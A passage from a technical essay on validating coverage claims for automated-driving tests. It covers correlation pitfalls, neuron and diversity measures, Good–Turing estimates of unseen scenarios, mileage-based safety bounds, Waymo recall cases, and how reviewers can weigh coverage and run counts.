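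Suppose a system fails 8% of the time in each of 216 equally likely cells. A random suite of 20 tests covers about 9% of the cells and produces 1.6 failures on average, while a suite of 200 covers about 60% and produces 16. Across many suites of different sizes, coverage and failures would be strongly correlated because larger suites increase both, even though no cell is more dangerous than any other. A correlation between coverage and crashes, such as the one reported for PhysCov, could therefore be due to suite size unless the suites were the same size.

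Differences between the people or programs that wrote the tests can have a similar effect. *Do Coverage and Mutation Scores of LLM-Generated Test Suites Correlate* (2026) compared coverage with the number of real bugs found by tests that language models wrote for ordinary software. When the study pooled the test suites without regard to size, every correlation was below 0.5, and one form of condition coverage reached only 0.19. When it averaged the results for each language model, the correlations became moderate to strong, with branch coverage among the best. This pattern would be expected if better models both cover more code and write better checks. Coverage could then help someone choose between test writers but would be much less useful for judging an individual suite.

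Researchers also have to decide whether to hold the number of tests or the computing time constant. Using equal numbers of tests shows whether the choice of tests matters, but using equal time shows which method is more useful in practice, because sorting inputs into classes takes time that a tester could use to run more tests. *On the Efficiency of Automated Testing* examines how much efficiency a systematic method loses as its analysis takes longer. In the earlier example with 100 inputs, a tester with two equal classes has at best a 0.16 probability of finding a failure, while one who skips the analysis and runs three random tests has a 0.22 probability. In driving, one simulation may take minutes, so choosing tests often takes little time by comparison. But Hawkins and Alexander's guided maps also took longer to run, which only an equal-time comparison takes into account.

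### Neuron coverage and surprise

Some measures define their items from the neural network's own activations, the numbers it computes inside its layers. Neuron coverage, which counts the neurons whose output has exceeded a threshold, is the best known. Surprise adequacy instead compares the activations for a test input with those for the training data. In a simple version:

1. Run the training data through the network and store the activations of one layer.
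2. Run the test input and measure the distance from its activations to the nearest stored ones. This distance is the input's surprise.
3. Divide the range of surprise into bands of equal width. Surprise coverage is the share of bands that contain at least one test.

For example, with ten bands between 0 and 5, tests with surprise values of 0.2, 0.4, 1.3 and 4.6 fill three bands, so coverage is 30%. If the tester extends the range to 10 and keeps the bands the same width, coverage falls to 15%. It may be unknown whether any realistic image has a surprise value of 10, so here too the tester chooses the denominator.

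In *Towards Reliable AI*, Neelofar and Aleti (2024) credit Kim and colleagues with the idea of generating tests across a wide range of surprise. The idea is appealing because a network seems more likely to fail on inputs unlike those it learned from. Most early evidence for such measures came from adversarial inputs. Researchers added images altered to fool the network and checked whether the score went up.

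This test is weak because the altered images both fool the network and produce unusual activations, so it does not show that a set of ordinary images with a higher score reveals more faults. Neelofar and Aleti cite three studies that found no significant correlation between such measures and the ability to detect faults. The survey *Coverage-Guided Testing for Deep Learning Models* (2025) cites attempts to refine the measures, such as DeepGauge, and a paper whose title states that structural coverage criteria for networks "could be misleading".

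The developers of NLC, a newer coverage criterion, expected a good criterion to score an ordinary test set higher than a set of altered inputs that was a tenth of the size and caused no wrong predictions. Only NLC did so, and they concluded that the other criteria were responding to the alterations instead of to faults. *Revisiting "Revisiting Neuron Coverage for DNN Testing"* (2026) rejects the premise that a test set's coverage should follow its ability to find faults, because a small set made up entirely of edge cases may find many faults while covering little. As a counterexample, the paper compares how many mutants each set exposes, where mutants are deliberately altered copies of a network that stand in for faulty ones.

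If the critique is right, a measure could rank test sets exactly as its designers expected and still be useless for predicting faults. For driving, these measures are also harder to use because the tester needs access to the network and its training data, which an outside assessor often lacks. They also score inputs individually, but a crash in a closed-loop test can build up from many small errors, none of them on a surprising image.

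### Diversity of the test set

An outside assessor can instead measure how much the tests differ from one another. The Shannon index, borrowed from ecology, scores how evenly the tests are spread over the values of a feature:

diversity = −Σ p(x) × ln p(x)

Here, p(x) is the share of tests with value x, and dividing by the logarithm of the number of values puts the index on a scale from 0 to 1. If 100 tests are split equally among five kinds of weather, the index is 1. If 96 are in clear weather and each of the other four kinds has one test, it is about 0.14. Both suites cover 100% of the weather choices, so the index distinguishes them but a coverage percentage does not.

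Neelofar and Aleti compared several such measures on two existing collections of simulated driving tests. One had 28,964 tests of the Apollo autopilot, where failure meant colliding with something or driving too close to it. The other had 5,639 lane-keeping tests, where failure meant leaving the lane. About 45% of the tests in each collection had failed. They drew 30 samples of 2,500 tests from each collection, setting the share of failing tests in each sample between 5% and 75%, and checked whether samples with more failures also had higher scores.

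They also proposed three measures that calculate areas on a two-dimensional map of every test. The map uses the features that best separate failing tests from passing ones.

| Measure | What it calculates | Correlation with the number of failing tests |
|---|---|---|
| Shannon index | How evenly tests are spread over each feature's values | Strongly positive in one collection, negative in the other |
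| Euclidean diversity | Average difference between tests | Moderate to high, but not significant in both |
| Compression distance | How much the tests differ when a program compresses them together | None, or not significant |
| Standard deviation | Spread around the average | None, or not significant |
| Area of all tests | Area of the map that the tests occupy | Very low |
| Coverage of the map | That area as a share of the area tests could occupy | Moderate, not significant |
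| Area of failing tests | Area where failing tests are in the majority | Very high and significant |

The area where failing tests are in the majority clearly performed best, but a tester can calculate it only after seeing which tests failed. It is also almost certain to grow when researchers replace passing tests with failing ones, as they did here. It may be a good way to show whether failures are alike or varied, but a tester can't use it to predict which of two suites will find more failures. No measure that a tester could calculate from the inputs alone worked consistently on both collections.

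Every sample in the study had 2,500 tests, so differences in suite size could not favour any measure. But the researchers chose the number of failures, so a positive correlation mainly shows that failing tests in the collection were more varied than passing ones. They also counted failing tests rather than distinct faults, so a thousand failures could all come from one mistake, much as the 52 accidents from DoppelTest came from four.

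More recent experiments by Franco-Vivo and by Cui and colleagues also give reason for caution, because high coverage came with few useful tests. But neither experiment seeded faults and checked which suites found them, so they show that high coverage does not always mean a suite finds failures, but do not measure how often this happens.

### How to validate a measure

A team that wants to use a coverage score as evidence can check it on its own system. These steps avoid the problems in the experiments above:

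1. **Fix the settings first.** Choose the categories, ranges and thresholds before looking at any failures. Otherwise it is easy to adjust them until the score fits the results.
2. **Build a large pool of tests and run them all.** The tester can then put together hundreds of different suites from the pool without running any more simulations.
3. **Compare suites of the same size.** Draw many random suites of, say, 100 tests, and the same number of suites selected for high coverage. To decide which selection method to use in practice, repeat the comparison with equal computing time.
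4. **Use real faults as well as seeded ones.** Real faults can come from earlier versions of the software, if the team knows what was wrong with them. Seeded faults are easier to control but may not resemble mistakes that developers or training would produce.
5. **Run every test on the unmodified system too.** If it crashes there as well, the crash is not evidence that the test found the seeded fault.
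6. **Repeat the runs.** If the unmodified system fails a test one time in three, a single failure of the faulty version means little. Three failures in a row would happen by chance only about 4% of the time.
7. **Count distinct faults.** If one correction removes ten failures, they count as one fault.

How hard the faults are to detect matters as much as the number of suites. Practically every suite of 100 tests will catch a fault that makes half of all tests fail, so that fault can't be used to tell a good coverage measure from a useless one. If a fault makes only one test in 200 fail, about 39% of random suites of 100 tests will catch it, so a better selection could catch it much more often. If selecting for coverage raised that figure to 60%, about 90 random suites and 90 selected for coverage would usually be enough to detect the difference.

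The right choice of seeded fault is less obvious for a learned driving policy. Changing the network's weights at random may produce a car that can't drive at all, which any test would reveal. A more realistic choice is to train a version without some of the data, such as scenes with cyclists at night, and check which suites expose the weakness. The tester should use several such gaps, and at least some should not match a category on the coverage list. If every missing group of data is also a coverage item, the experiment will overstate how well the coverage score predicts faults.

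If high-coverage suites find an average of 6.1 of 12 faults and random suites find 6.0, the difference between 70% and 90% coverage is no evidence that fewer faults remain. The tester can still use the list of uncovered items to plan tests, since a particular gap may be worth examining. If the averages are instead 8 and 6, the score is useful for that system and that kind of fault, and the next step is to see which faults account for the difference. In Hawkins and Alexander's experiment, more than half of the advantage came from overtaking, so more tests of overtaking might have achieved the same gain directly.

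The team should repeat the check after major changes. Hamlet and Taylor point out that once developers fix the faults a class was good at exposing, there is no reason to expect that class to reveal more. Retraining can also move a learned policy's weaknesses to situations that the old faults didn't involve.

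## Estimating what the categories leave out

A tester can fill every cell in a table, show that the coverage score predicts faults, and still not know how often the car will meet something the table omits. *In the Driver's Seat* describes practitioners who had ways to extend their scenario collections, such as looking for new combinations in road data, but who reported no established method for deciding when a collection is sufficient. Statistics can give a partial answer, because encounters that nobody selected provide information about future ones.

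### Known and unknown hazardous scenarios

ISO 21448 is a standard for the safety of the intended functionality (SOTIF), which concerns danger that arises when nothing has broken. For example, a camera may work as designed and still fail to show a cyclist against a low sun. *White Paper Machine Learning in Certified Systems* (2021) explains that the standard classifies scenarios by whether they lead to an unsafe situation and whether the developers know about them in advance. That gives four groups, illustrated here with invented examples.

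| | Known | Unknown |
|---|---|---|
| Not hazardous | The car follows a lorry in light rain, as it did in tests | The car would pass a horse-drawn carriage safely, but nobody has tried |
| Hazardous | A low sun hides cyclists, and engineers are working on it | The car would drive into a flooded underpass, and nobody has thought of testing one |

Developers look for events that trigger unsafe behaviour, then change the system or restrict its ODD to shrink both hazardous groups. A coverage percentage describes only the "known" column.

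A scenario's place in the table depends on the software version and on what the developers know, so outsiders can help move scenarios out of the unknown column. *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part II* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports third-party tests of the open-source system Autoware.Universe in simulation and on a track. The system showed 6 of the 14 competencies tested and crashed about once every 330 miles, and the tests revealed several unsafe scenarios that nobody had known about. Generating such scenarios on purpose is harder. *Is Scenario Generation Ready for SOTIF?* (Birkemeyer, King and Schaefer, 2023) reviews the existing techniques and concludes that the scenarios they produce do not meet the standard's requirements.

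### The chance that the next encounter is new

Suppose a tester logs n encounters from ordinary driving and assigns each to a kind. The missing mass is the probability that the next encounter is of a kind not yet in the log. The tester can estimate it from the number of kinds that appear exactly once.

Let p_i be the probability that an encounter is of kind i. The next encounter is the first of kind i if all n earlier ones missed that kind and this one does not. Adding up over all kinds gives

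expected missing mass = Σ p_i × (1 − p_i)^n

A kind appears exactly once if it turns up in one of the n encounters and in none of the other n − 1, so

expected number of kinds seen once = Σ n × p_i × (1 − p_i)^(n−1)

Dividing the second line by n gives the first line with n − 1 in place of n. With thousands of encounters that difference is negligible. If N1 is the number of kinds seen once, then

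missing mass ≈ N1 / n

The Good–Turing estimate, which I. J. Good published in 1953 from an idea of Alan Turing's, gives the probability that the next encounter will be of a kind not yet seen, without requiring the unknown probability of each kind. The estimate is N1 / n, where N1 is the number of kinds seen exactly once and n is the number of independent encounters. If 10,000 encounters include 60 kinds seen exactly once, the probability is about 60/10,000, or 0.6%. The standard error is roughly √(N1 + 2 × N2) / n, where N2 is the number of kinds seen twice. If N2 is 20, the standard error is 0.1%, so a 95% range runs from about 0.4% to 0.8%.

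One example of a kind is rarely enough to test on. *Blind-Spot Mass* (2026) extends the reasoning to machine learning systems that need a minimum number of examples of each kind. In the same log, kinds seen exactly once should make up about 2 × N2 / n = 0.4% of future encounters. Kinds with at most one example, including the unseen kinds, should make up about 1%.

A related formula, Chao1, estimates how many kinds are missing. A standard inequality between sums (Cauchy–Schwarz) shows that, on average, the number of unseen kinds is at least

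N1² / (2 × N2)

which here is 3,600 / 40 = 90. If those 90 kinds shared the 0.6% equally, each would come up about once in 15,000 encounters. The true number could be far higher. Imagine that the roads also held 10,000 further kinds, each with a probability of one in 100 million. In 10,000 encounters they would add, on average, one kind to the 60 seen once, and the estimate would go from 90 to 93.

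Neither formula measures whether the unseen kinds are dangerous. Both require encounters to be independent, a condition driving logs easily violate. For example, one overtaking manoeuvre could be counted twice in de Gelder and colleagues' motorway data. If every rare event enters a log twice, no kind appears exactly once and the estimated missing mass is zero, however much is missing. The tester should therefore count each event once, even if it appears in several records.

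### How much data before a list counts as complete

Hauer, Schmidt and colleagues (2019), in *Did We Test All Scenarios for Automated and Autonomous Driving Systems?*, approach the problem from the other end. They compare scenario types to the football pictures that children collect, and calculate how many a collector must draw to have the full set:

1. Count how often each known type occurs in the driving data.
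2. Add one hypothetical type that nobody has seen, with a chosen probability p_new, and scale the others down to make room.
3. Simulate random draws until every type, including the hypothetical one, has appeared at least once. Repeat this many times.
4. Find the number of draws that was enough in 95% (or 99%) of the simulations.

If the real data contain more scenarios than that and no new type has appeared, data collection can stop.

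*Assessing the Completeness of Traffic Scenario Categories for Automated Highway Driving Functions* (Roßberg, Neumeier and colleagues, 2025) repeated the calculation with categories that a neural network had formed from real motorway recordings. The table gives the number of scenarios needed for 95% certainty. The bottom row gives the number needed to see the hypothetical type, whether or not the others have appeared.

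| List of types | p_new = 0.001 | p_new = 0.0001 | p_new = 0.00001 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hauer, 15 motorway types | 2,991 | 29,966 | 332,544 |
| Hauer, 45 motorway types | 3,001 | 30,312 | 333,595 |
| Hauer, 30 city types | 46,007 | 47,876 | 299,600 |
| Roßberg, 64 categories | 3,853 | 29,544 | 296,881 |
| Roßberg, 128 categories | 29,986 | 35,549 | 301,999 |
| Roßberg, 253 categories | 35,773 | 39,144 | 296,292 |
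| New type alone | 2,995 | 29,956 | 299,572 |

Hauer and colleagues invented the three distributions shown here. They concluded that the number of known types hardly matters as long as the hypothetical type is the rarest. The answer is then about 3 divided by p_new. (Their two motorway results in the last column are 11% above that, which is far more than the scatter between their runs can explain.)

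Roßberg and colleagues say their results contradict this, since going from 64 to 128 categories raised the requirement from 3,853 to 29,986. I think the contradiction is only apparent, because one nearly empty category seems to explain the jump. Their training data held 9,841 scenarios, and a category containing only one of them would need about 29,500 draws to turn up again with 95% certainty. The same happens with Hauer's city list, where half of the types are very rare. In both cases, most of the simulated draws are needed to find types the tester already knows, so their number doesn't show whether other types are missing. As Roßberg and colleagues point out, the number of categories does matter indirectly, because a finer list contains rarer categories and the tester should then look for rarer new ones.

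For the 45-type list, Hauer and colleagues assume 50,000 collected scenarios, more than the 46,561 they need for 99% certainty at p_new = 0.0001. Strictly, the calculation shows that a type that common would have had a 99% chance of appearing. This differs from their conclusion that, with 99% probability, no unseen type that common exists. The calculation also considers only one type at a time. Suppose there are 1,000 other types, each with a probability of one in 100,000. After 50,000 scenarios, about 600 of them would still be unseen, and those 600 would together make up 0.6% of traffic. The stopping rule would still be met, but Good–Turing would detect the gap because about 300 of the 1,000 types would have appeared exactly once.

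Hauer and colleagues warn that collecting more data in flat regions is unlikely to reveal the types of scenario that occur in the mountains. This warning applies to all of these estimates.

### What counts as a kind

Like coverage scores, all these figures depend on how finely the tester divides encounters into kinds. The missing mass is zero if every encounter counts as "traffic", and close to 100% if two encounters must match in every sensor reading to count as the same kind.

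In *Tree-Based Scenario Classification*, Schallau, Naujokat and colleagues (2023) show how much this matters within a single data set. They recorded 100 five-minute runs in CARLA and treated each vehicle in turn as the ego vehicle, which gave 113,767 segments. They then classified the same segments in several ways.

| What the classes describe | Share of possible classes observed |
|---|---|
| Driving in relation to roads, lanes and signs | 100% |
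| Weather, light and traffic density | 97% |
| Driving in relation to other road users | 72% |
| Roads and other road users together | 48% |
| All of these together | 26% |

The coarsest description was complete after 12,233 segments. The full description still had 3,702 empty classes at the end, and many of them probably result more from the simulator than from traffic. CARLA's autopilot drove all the vehicles, and overtaking occurred in only 0.25% of the segments on multi-lane roads. The three maps had a single junction with a yield sign, on a small side road, so "yield sign" never occurred together with heavy traffic. More runs with the same autopilot and maps would leave most of these classes empty.

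Some methods cannot detect new kinds of scenario. The network that Roßberg and colleagues trained assigns every scenario to the nearest existing category, so it labels a car swerving around a mattress as a lane change. They also balanced the data to contain roughly equal numbers of left lane changes, right lane changes and drives without a lane change, so the category frequencies do not match those of real traffic. Category lists written by people also miss new kinds of scenario if every recording must be assigned to a listed category. A list needs a "none of these" category, and someone has to review the recordings assigned to it.

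A workable rule is to count an encounter as a new kind only if it requires a response that no listed kind requires. A sofa and a mattress in the lane are then one kind, but an officer waving traffic through a red light is a separate kind. The tester has to set the rule before counting, because merging a few kinds afterwards can lower the missing mass to whatever figure someone wants to report.

### What miles driven can show

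The 3 in Hauer's results also appears in the usual calculation for distance. If harmful events happen independently and at a constant rate r per mile, the probability of none in n miles is e^(−rn). This probability falls to 5% when rn is about 3. If a fleet drives n miles without an event, we can rule out, with 95% confidence, any rate above about 3/n per mile.

Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of the RAND Corporation applied this to road deaths in *Driving to Safety* (2016). At the American rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles, a fleet would have to drive about 275 million miles without a death to show that it is no worse than human drivers. If one death occurs during the test, the distance rises to about 435 million miles. At the 2022 rate of 1.34, given in *Risk Assessment of Autonomous Driving* (2026), the distance without a death is about 224 million miles. Safer roads require longer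 tests, and Hauer and colleagues cite a calculation for German motorways that gives 6.61 billion kilometres.

Driverless fleets have since driven distances of this order. Waymo, the robotaxi company owned by Alphabet, reported more than 220 million driverless miles up to March 2026 in an update quoted in CleanTechnica's *Waymo Shares Stunning Safety Update* (2026). Its cars were in 94% fewer crashes with serious or fatal injuries than human drivers in the same areas, and 82% fewer with any reported injury.

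Those are the company's own figures, and the peer-reviewed evidence covers fewer miles. *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks* (2025) analysed 56.7 million miles and divided crashes into eleven groups. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) reports that the largest reduction was in collisions between vehicles at intersections. A separate study of insurance claims over 25.3 million miles, summarised in *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026), found 92% fewer bodily injury claims than for the general driving population and 90% fewer than for recent cars with driver assistance.

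This is strong evidence about injuries, which are common enough to count, but much weaker evidence about deaths. Even if there had been no deaths in the 220 million miles, the 3/n bound would be 1.36 deaths per 100 million miles, almost exactly the national rate. The miles also come from many software releases, while the formula assumes one unchanging system. The range of roads is limited too. Quartz (2026) reports analysts' reservation that the cars drive only on pre-mapped urban roads, and Waymo's comparison covers surface streets but not freeways.

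Mileage includes whatever the cars met, in realistic proportions, whether or not anyone had listed it. A low injury rate is therefore evidence about the unknown hazardous group too, which no scenario list can provide. But it is evidence about the total risk, not about each kind of encounter. Suppose one kind arises on average once in 100 million miles and always kills somebody. It alone would produce a death rate three quarters as high as that of human drivers, yet a fleet would have an 11% chance of not meeting it in 220 million miles.

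With a scenario list, the tester can stage that encounter hundreds of times before release, see which condition causes the failure and repeat the tests on every new version. It is hard to convert evidence from distance driven into evidence from scenarios, or the reverse. *Defining Required and Feasible Test Coverage for Scenario-Based Validation* converts the required distance into a number of scenarios and finds that testers can feasibly simulate only about a tenth of what is required.

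Crash records can at least show which categories deserve more tests. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* compares the mix of crash types for driverless cars and human drivers, which requires no mileage data. If a driverless system has 80% fewer crashes than human drivers overall but only 50% fewer turning crashes, turning crashes make up a share of its crashes two and a half times as large as theirs. Testers can then see where the system improves least on human drivers, but not how often it crashes.

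### The heavy-tail argument

Finding and fixing hazards one by one works well if each fix removes a noticeable part of the risk. In *Positive Trust Balance for Self-Driving Car Deployment*, Koopman and Wagner (2020) argue that fixes may not do this. If the events that trigger unsafe behaviour have a heavy-tailed distribution, very rare kinds of event together make up a large part of the total. Finding enough of them to be highly confident that the system is safe could then cost more than any developer can afford, even if all the evidence about known hazards looks good.

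Two invented extremes show the difference.

| | Few kinds | Many kinds |
|---|---|---|
| Number of hazardous kinds | 10 | 100,000 |
| How often each arises | once in 1 million miles | once in 10 billion miles |
| Hazardous encounters per million miles | 10 | 10 |
| Kinds seen in the first 3 million miles | 9 or 10 | 30 |
| Hazard rate left after fixing all of those | 5% | 99.97% |

Both teams start with equally dangerous cars, and both fix every hazard they find. After 3 million miles, one car is twenty times safer and the other is hardly any safer. A list of known hazards would show 100% of them fixed in both cases.

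A team can use Good–Turing to distinguish the two cases if it counts only hazardous encounters and keeps counting encounters of a kind it has already fixed. In the first case, one or two of about 30 hazardous encounters would be the only one of their kind, giving an estimated missing mass of about 5%. In the second, practically all 30 would be, giving an estimate close to 100%, and the team would have good reason to expect the next hazardous encounter to be of a new kind too.

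In the simulated traffic of Schallau and colleagues, 15 of the 175 observed combinations of road and traffic accounted for three quarters of all segments, and the other 160 formed a long tail. One reply to the argument is that the situations in a long tail need not each pose a different hazard. A car that stops for any large object in its lane handles sofas, mattresses and fallen trees alike, whether or not it has met them before. How far this holds for a learned system depends on the uniformity hypothesis. The autopilots that Li and colleagues tested behaved inconsistently, which is a reason for caution.

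The crash record also limits estimates of how much harm unknown hazards are causing now on the roads where those cars drive, because hazards that often injured people would have shown up in 220 million miles. It is weak evidence about hazards that are both very rare and catastrophic, or about a new city, where the unknown hazards may be different.

Better data on frequencies would help to settle the matter. *Statistical Modelling of Driving Scenarios in Road Traffic using Fleet Data* (Reichenbächer, Hipp and Bringmann, 2024) describes a Mercedes-Benz project that aims to use data from ordinary production cars to estimate how often concrete scenarios occur. Koopman and Wagner regard monitoring in service as essential alongside improvement during development, so that the search for triggering events continues after the cars are on the road.

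### Three failures on the road

Waymo's recall filings with the American road safety regulator, NHTSA, describe failures that someone could have looked for in advance. Each might have happened because the test list lacked a category, because it lacked a combination of categories, or because the car mishandled a case that was on the list. Outsiders do not know what Waymo had tested, so the causes given here are inferences.

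In 2025, Waymo's cars drove past school buses that had stopped with their red lights flashing. CBS News' *Waymo recalls more than 3,000 vehicles over faulty software* reports 20 such incidents in Austin and six in Atlanta by 5 December. Waymo's test categories very likely included stopped school buses, since all 50 states require drivers to stop for them. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) covers software released from 20 August 2025 until just before the 5 November release, which suggests that an update introduced the fault. If so, the categories covered this case but the car handled it wrongly, and any school bus test run before the update was out of date.

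The filing also states that no collisions occurred, so the incidents would not have changed the crash rate per mile. The 3/n rule can still help if the tester counts encounters with stopped buses instead of miles. A corrected car must meet about 3,000 stopped buses without a violation to show that it passes fewer than one in 1,000. The fix evidently needed such a check, because *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control*, in The Straits Times, reports that NHTSA reopened the matter in November 2026 and that most of the violations had happened after Waymo said the remedy was in place.

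According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), an empty Waymo car came to an impassable flooded stretch of a road with a 40 mph limit on 20 April 2026, slowed down, and drove in. ABC7 News' *Waymo recalls over 3,500 vehicles after robotaxi entered flooded Texas road* (2026) quotes the explanation that on faster roads the car "may slow but not stop" after detecting such a lane. The software therefore had some way of representing a flooded lane, and the failure depended on a second category, the speed of the road. A pairwise suite that included both categories would have contained the combination of a flooded lane and a faster road. It would have caught the fault only if its oracle required the car to stop, because an oracle that checked only for collisions would have passed a car that slowed down and drove into deep water.

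On 8 May 2026, an officer directing traffic by hand signalled a Waymo car to stop, and it did. Cross-traffic then hid the officer, the junction looked clear, and the car moved forward and collided with a vehicle that emerged from behind a large obstruction. This account comes from AutoSpies' *Waymo Recalls Its ENTIRE Robotaxi Fleet* (2026), and The Straits Times confirms that the officer was temporarily hidden. The tests probably lacked this combination of events in this order. A test where the officer stepped out from behind a van and then gave the signal could have had both the tags "officer" and "hidden road user" without covering that order. A scene graph of the last moment would not have contained the officer. The tester needs an item that extends over time, such as "an officer stops the car and then disappears from view before releasing it".

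Any careful list would include buses, floods and police officers, so all three failures involved things people could have imagined. This is only weak evidence against the heavy-tail argument, because recalls mostly follow defects that recur or that engineers can identify, and a strange event that happened once may never lead to a filing.

### Adding categories from fleet experience

After a failure, it is usually better to ask which distinction the list lacked than to add the exact event to it. For the flood, that would mean testing flooded lanes at every speed limit, and perhaps other surfaces that look drivable but are not, such as freshly poured concrete.

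A failure can also have more than one cause. Motor1's *Waymo Is Facing A Major Recall Over A Dangerous Driving Glitch* (2026) reports that by mid-2026 Waymo cars had entered closed freeway construction zones at least 13 times, six of them in Phoenix and seven in San Francisco. According to the filing quoted in *Waymos Recalled Over Risk They’ll Drive at Speed Into Freeway Construction Zones*, the car either failed to recognise the zone or prioritised avoiding other hazards. Testing the first explanation requires construction zones with varied cones, signs and lighting. Testing the second requires a zone that the car recognises and another hazard that pushes the car towards it. A single new category called "construction zone" would cover neither properly. Waymo's cars kept entering construction zones even after the category was recognised, and California barred them from its freeways in November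 2026.

Adding an item that no test has covered lowers the coverage score even though it improves the list, as a rain tag could have done for the motorway data. A team under pressure to keep the score up therefore has a reason not to add such items. Reporting the score on both the old and new lists removes some of that pressure. Recounting the original recordings against the new list may also show that an earlier drive already contained the new item under another name.

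Developers respond to some failures by narrowing the operational design domain (ODD) instead of adding test categories. After the flooding, Waymo added more weather-related restrictions to its maps, according to Motor1. That takes some floods out of the ODD, but the car still has to cope with water that rises after it has set out.

A company can also learn from encounters that other fleets have recorded. *Operationalization of Scenario-Based Safety Assessment of Automated Driving Systems* (2025) describes how the European SUNRISE project links separate scenario databases through a common interface, so that users can search them together. Pooling can show that a kind of event recorded only once in one database has also occurred in another. For a Good–Turing estimate, the databases must define kinds in the same way. If the same kind of event is labeled "flood" in one database and "standing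 water" in another, the pooled log contains two kinds seen once instead of one kind seen twice, and the estimate of the missing mass is too high.

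## Judging a coverage claim before release

Before a release, a reviewer may receive the results of all this testing as a single statement, such as "95% of the ODD is covered". The reviewer could work for an approval authority, an insurer or the company's own safety board. To find out what the statement means, the reviewer can ask six questions, in this order:

1. What are the items? They could be single choices, pairs of choices, scene graphs or cells in a table. They could also include situations that the developer considered but never ran. Ciuffo, Dona and colleagues (2024), in *Interpretation of EU Regulation 2022/1426*, guidance from the European Commission's research centre, accept that a manufacturer may consider a foreseeable situation and then leave it out of testing after a risk analysis.
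2. Who listed the items, and from what data? A list based on recordings from one city reflects that city's traffic. The reviewer should also ask which items the developer has added, merged or removed since the last release.
3. How many valid runs did each item get? The reviewer needs the lowest number, because an average of 50 runs per item is compatible with a single run for some of them.
4. What counted as a pass? The rule on retries matters as well as the oracle. If the car fails half the time and the tester may repeat a failed run twice, the car ends up with a pass 87.5% of the time.
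5. Which items are missing, and why? The team may have run out of time, the simulator may be unable to reproduce the situation, or the car may have failed there in early trials.
6. Which software version did the tests use? If the company wants to release a different one, the 95% describes another system.

A reviewer with time for only one question should ask which items the test suite does not cover, because two suites with the same coverage percentage can leave very different amounts of risk untested.

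### Two suites that each cover 95 of 100 cells

Suppose a developer divides an ODD into 100 cells. Suite A omits five cells where a failure would do little harm, such as reversing too close to a bollard in a car park. Suite B omits five where a failure could kill somebody, such as a pedestrian stepping onto a fast road at night. The reviewer can compare the two by weighting each cell:

weighted coverage = (sum of e × s over covered cells) / (sum of e × s over all cells)

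The exposure e is the number of times the car meets the cell per million kilometres, and the severity s is a score for the harm a failure there would cause. The values in the table are invented.

| Cells | Encounters per million km, all cells in the row | Harm score | Encounters × harm | Share of total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five mild cells, missing from Suite A | 10 | 1 | 10 | 0.1% |
| Five severe cells, missing from Suite B | 20 | 100 | 2,000 | 20% |
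| The other 90 | 1,598 | 5 | 7,990 | 79.9% |

Weighted coverage is 99.9% for Suite A and 80% for Suite B. If the cells were weighted only by frequency, the two suites would score almost the same, because the cells Suite A misses make up 0.6% of encounters and the cells Suite B misses make up 1.2%.

The harm scores are a judgement, and they have a large effect on weighted coverage. Scoring the severe cells 20 instead of 100 raises Suite B's weighted coverage from 80% to about 95%. The reviewer therefore needs the scores and the source of the encounter rates.

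The weights also do not measure how often the car fails. If it fails in 1% of the severe encounters that Suite B left out, it has one serious failure every 5 million kilometres. A fleet of 1,000 cars, each driving 200 kilometres a day, would have one every 25 days.

The plain percentage is still useful alongside a weighted one. Ciuffo and colleagues separate coverage from distribution, much as the aviation work separates completeness from representativeness. The plain percentage suits the search for omissions, and it reflects a gap even when the harm score assigned to that gap is too low.

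### How many runs each cell needs

A cell usually counts as covered after one run, but one pass is very weak evidence about how often the car fails there. If the car fails with probability p and the runs are independent, it passes n runs in a row with probability (1 − p)^n. Setting this to 5% and solving for p gives a 95% upper bound on the failure rate:

upper bound = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

| Runs per cell, all passed | Upper bound on the failure rate | Runs for 95 cells |
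|---|---|---|
| 1 | 95% | 95 |
| 10 | 26% | 950 |
| 30 | 9.5% | 2,850 |
| 100 | 3.0% | 9,500 |
| 300 | 1.0% | 28,500 |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 285,000 |

After 10 passes in 10 runs, the true failure rate could still be as high as about 26%. If one of the 10 runs fails, the bound rises to 39%. At one minute per run, a single computer could finish 28,500 runs in 20 days. On a test track, where a run might take ten minutes to set up and drive, the same number would take 4,750 hours. Only simulation can realistically supply that many runs, provided the simulator is valid for those cells.

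A developer might instead pool the cells and report 950 passes out of 950, which gives an upper bound of 0.32% on the failure rate. This is a fair bound on the average over equally weighted cells. But if one cell fails a quarter of the time and the others never fail, the average is 0.26%, which is within the bound. The pooled result therefore doesn't rule out a 25% failure rate in the cell for a pedestrian at night.

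Ten runs per cell will also miss some moderately bad cells. If the car fails 10% of the time in five of the 95 cells, each of those five has a 35% chance of passing all ten runs. On average, between one and two of them will show no failures.

The runs have to differ. Ten repetitions of an identical scenario in a deterministic simulator count as one run. If the tester draws new distances and speeds from the cell for each run, the bound applies to the mix of values drawn, so the reviewer should check that the mix includes the severe end of the range.

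A faultless cell tested with n runs leaves an uncertainty of roughly its weight times 3/n. On a limited budget, the total uncertainty is smallest when the tester gives each cell runs in proportion to the square root of its weight, rather than equal numbers, so a cell with four times the weight gets twice the runs. In the example, each severe cell would get about twice as many runs as an average ordinary cell.

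### Evidence after retraining

When a programmer changes a routine in conventional code, engineers can trace which parts of the program use it and retest those parts. Retraining a network can change most of its weights, and its outputs share many of those weights. Extra training on cyclists at night may therefore alter how the car merges in daylight, and nobody can tell from the new weights which cells the change affected. Runs of the old version are then evidence about a different system in every cell, including those unrelated to the reason for retraining.

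Teams usually run a regression suite, a set of tests they repeat on every version. It is most useful when they compare results test by test. Suppose the old version passed 950 of 1,000 tests and the new one passes 970. If retraining fixed 30 failures and introduced 10 new ones, the pass rate has improved, but the reviewer needs to see those 10 before approving the release.

Waabi, which develops self-driving lorries, describes a tool called GUARD that makes this comparison across a range of scenario parameters. Waabi says the tool estimates which of two versions is less likely to violate a safety requirement and highlights the parameter region where the system went from passing to failing. The company suggests that safety experts supply the requirements and an ODD described by parameters, so the comparison still depends on which requirements and parameters they include.

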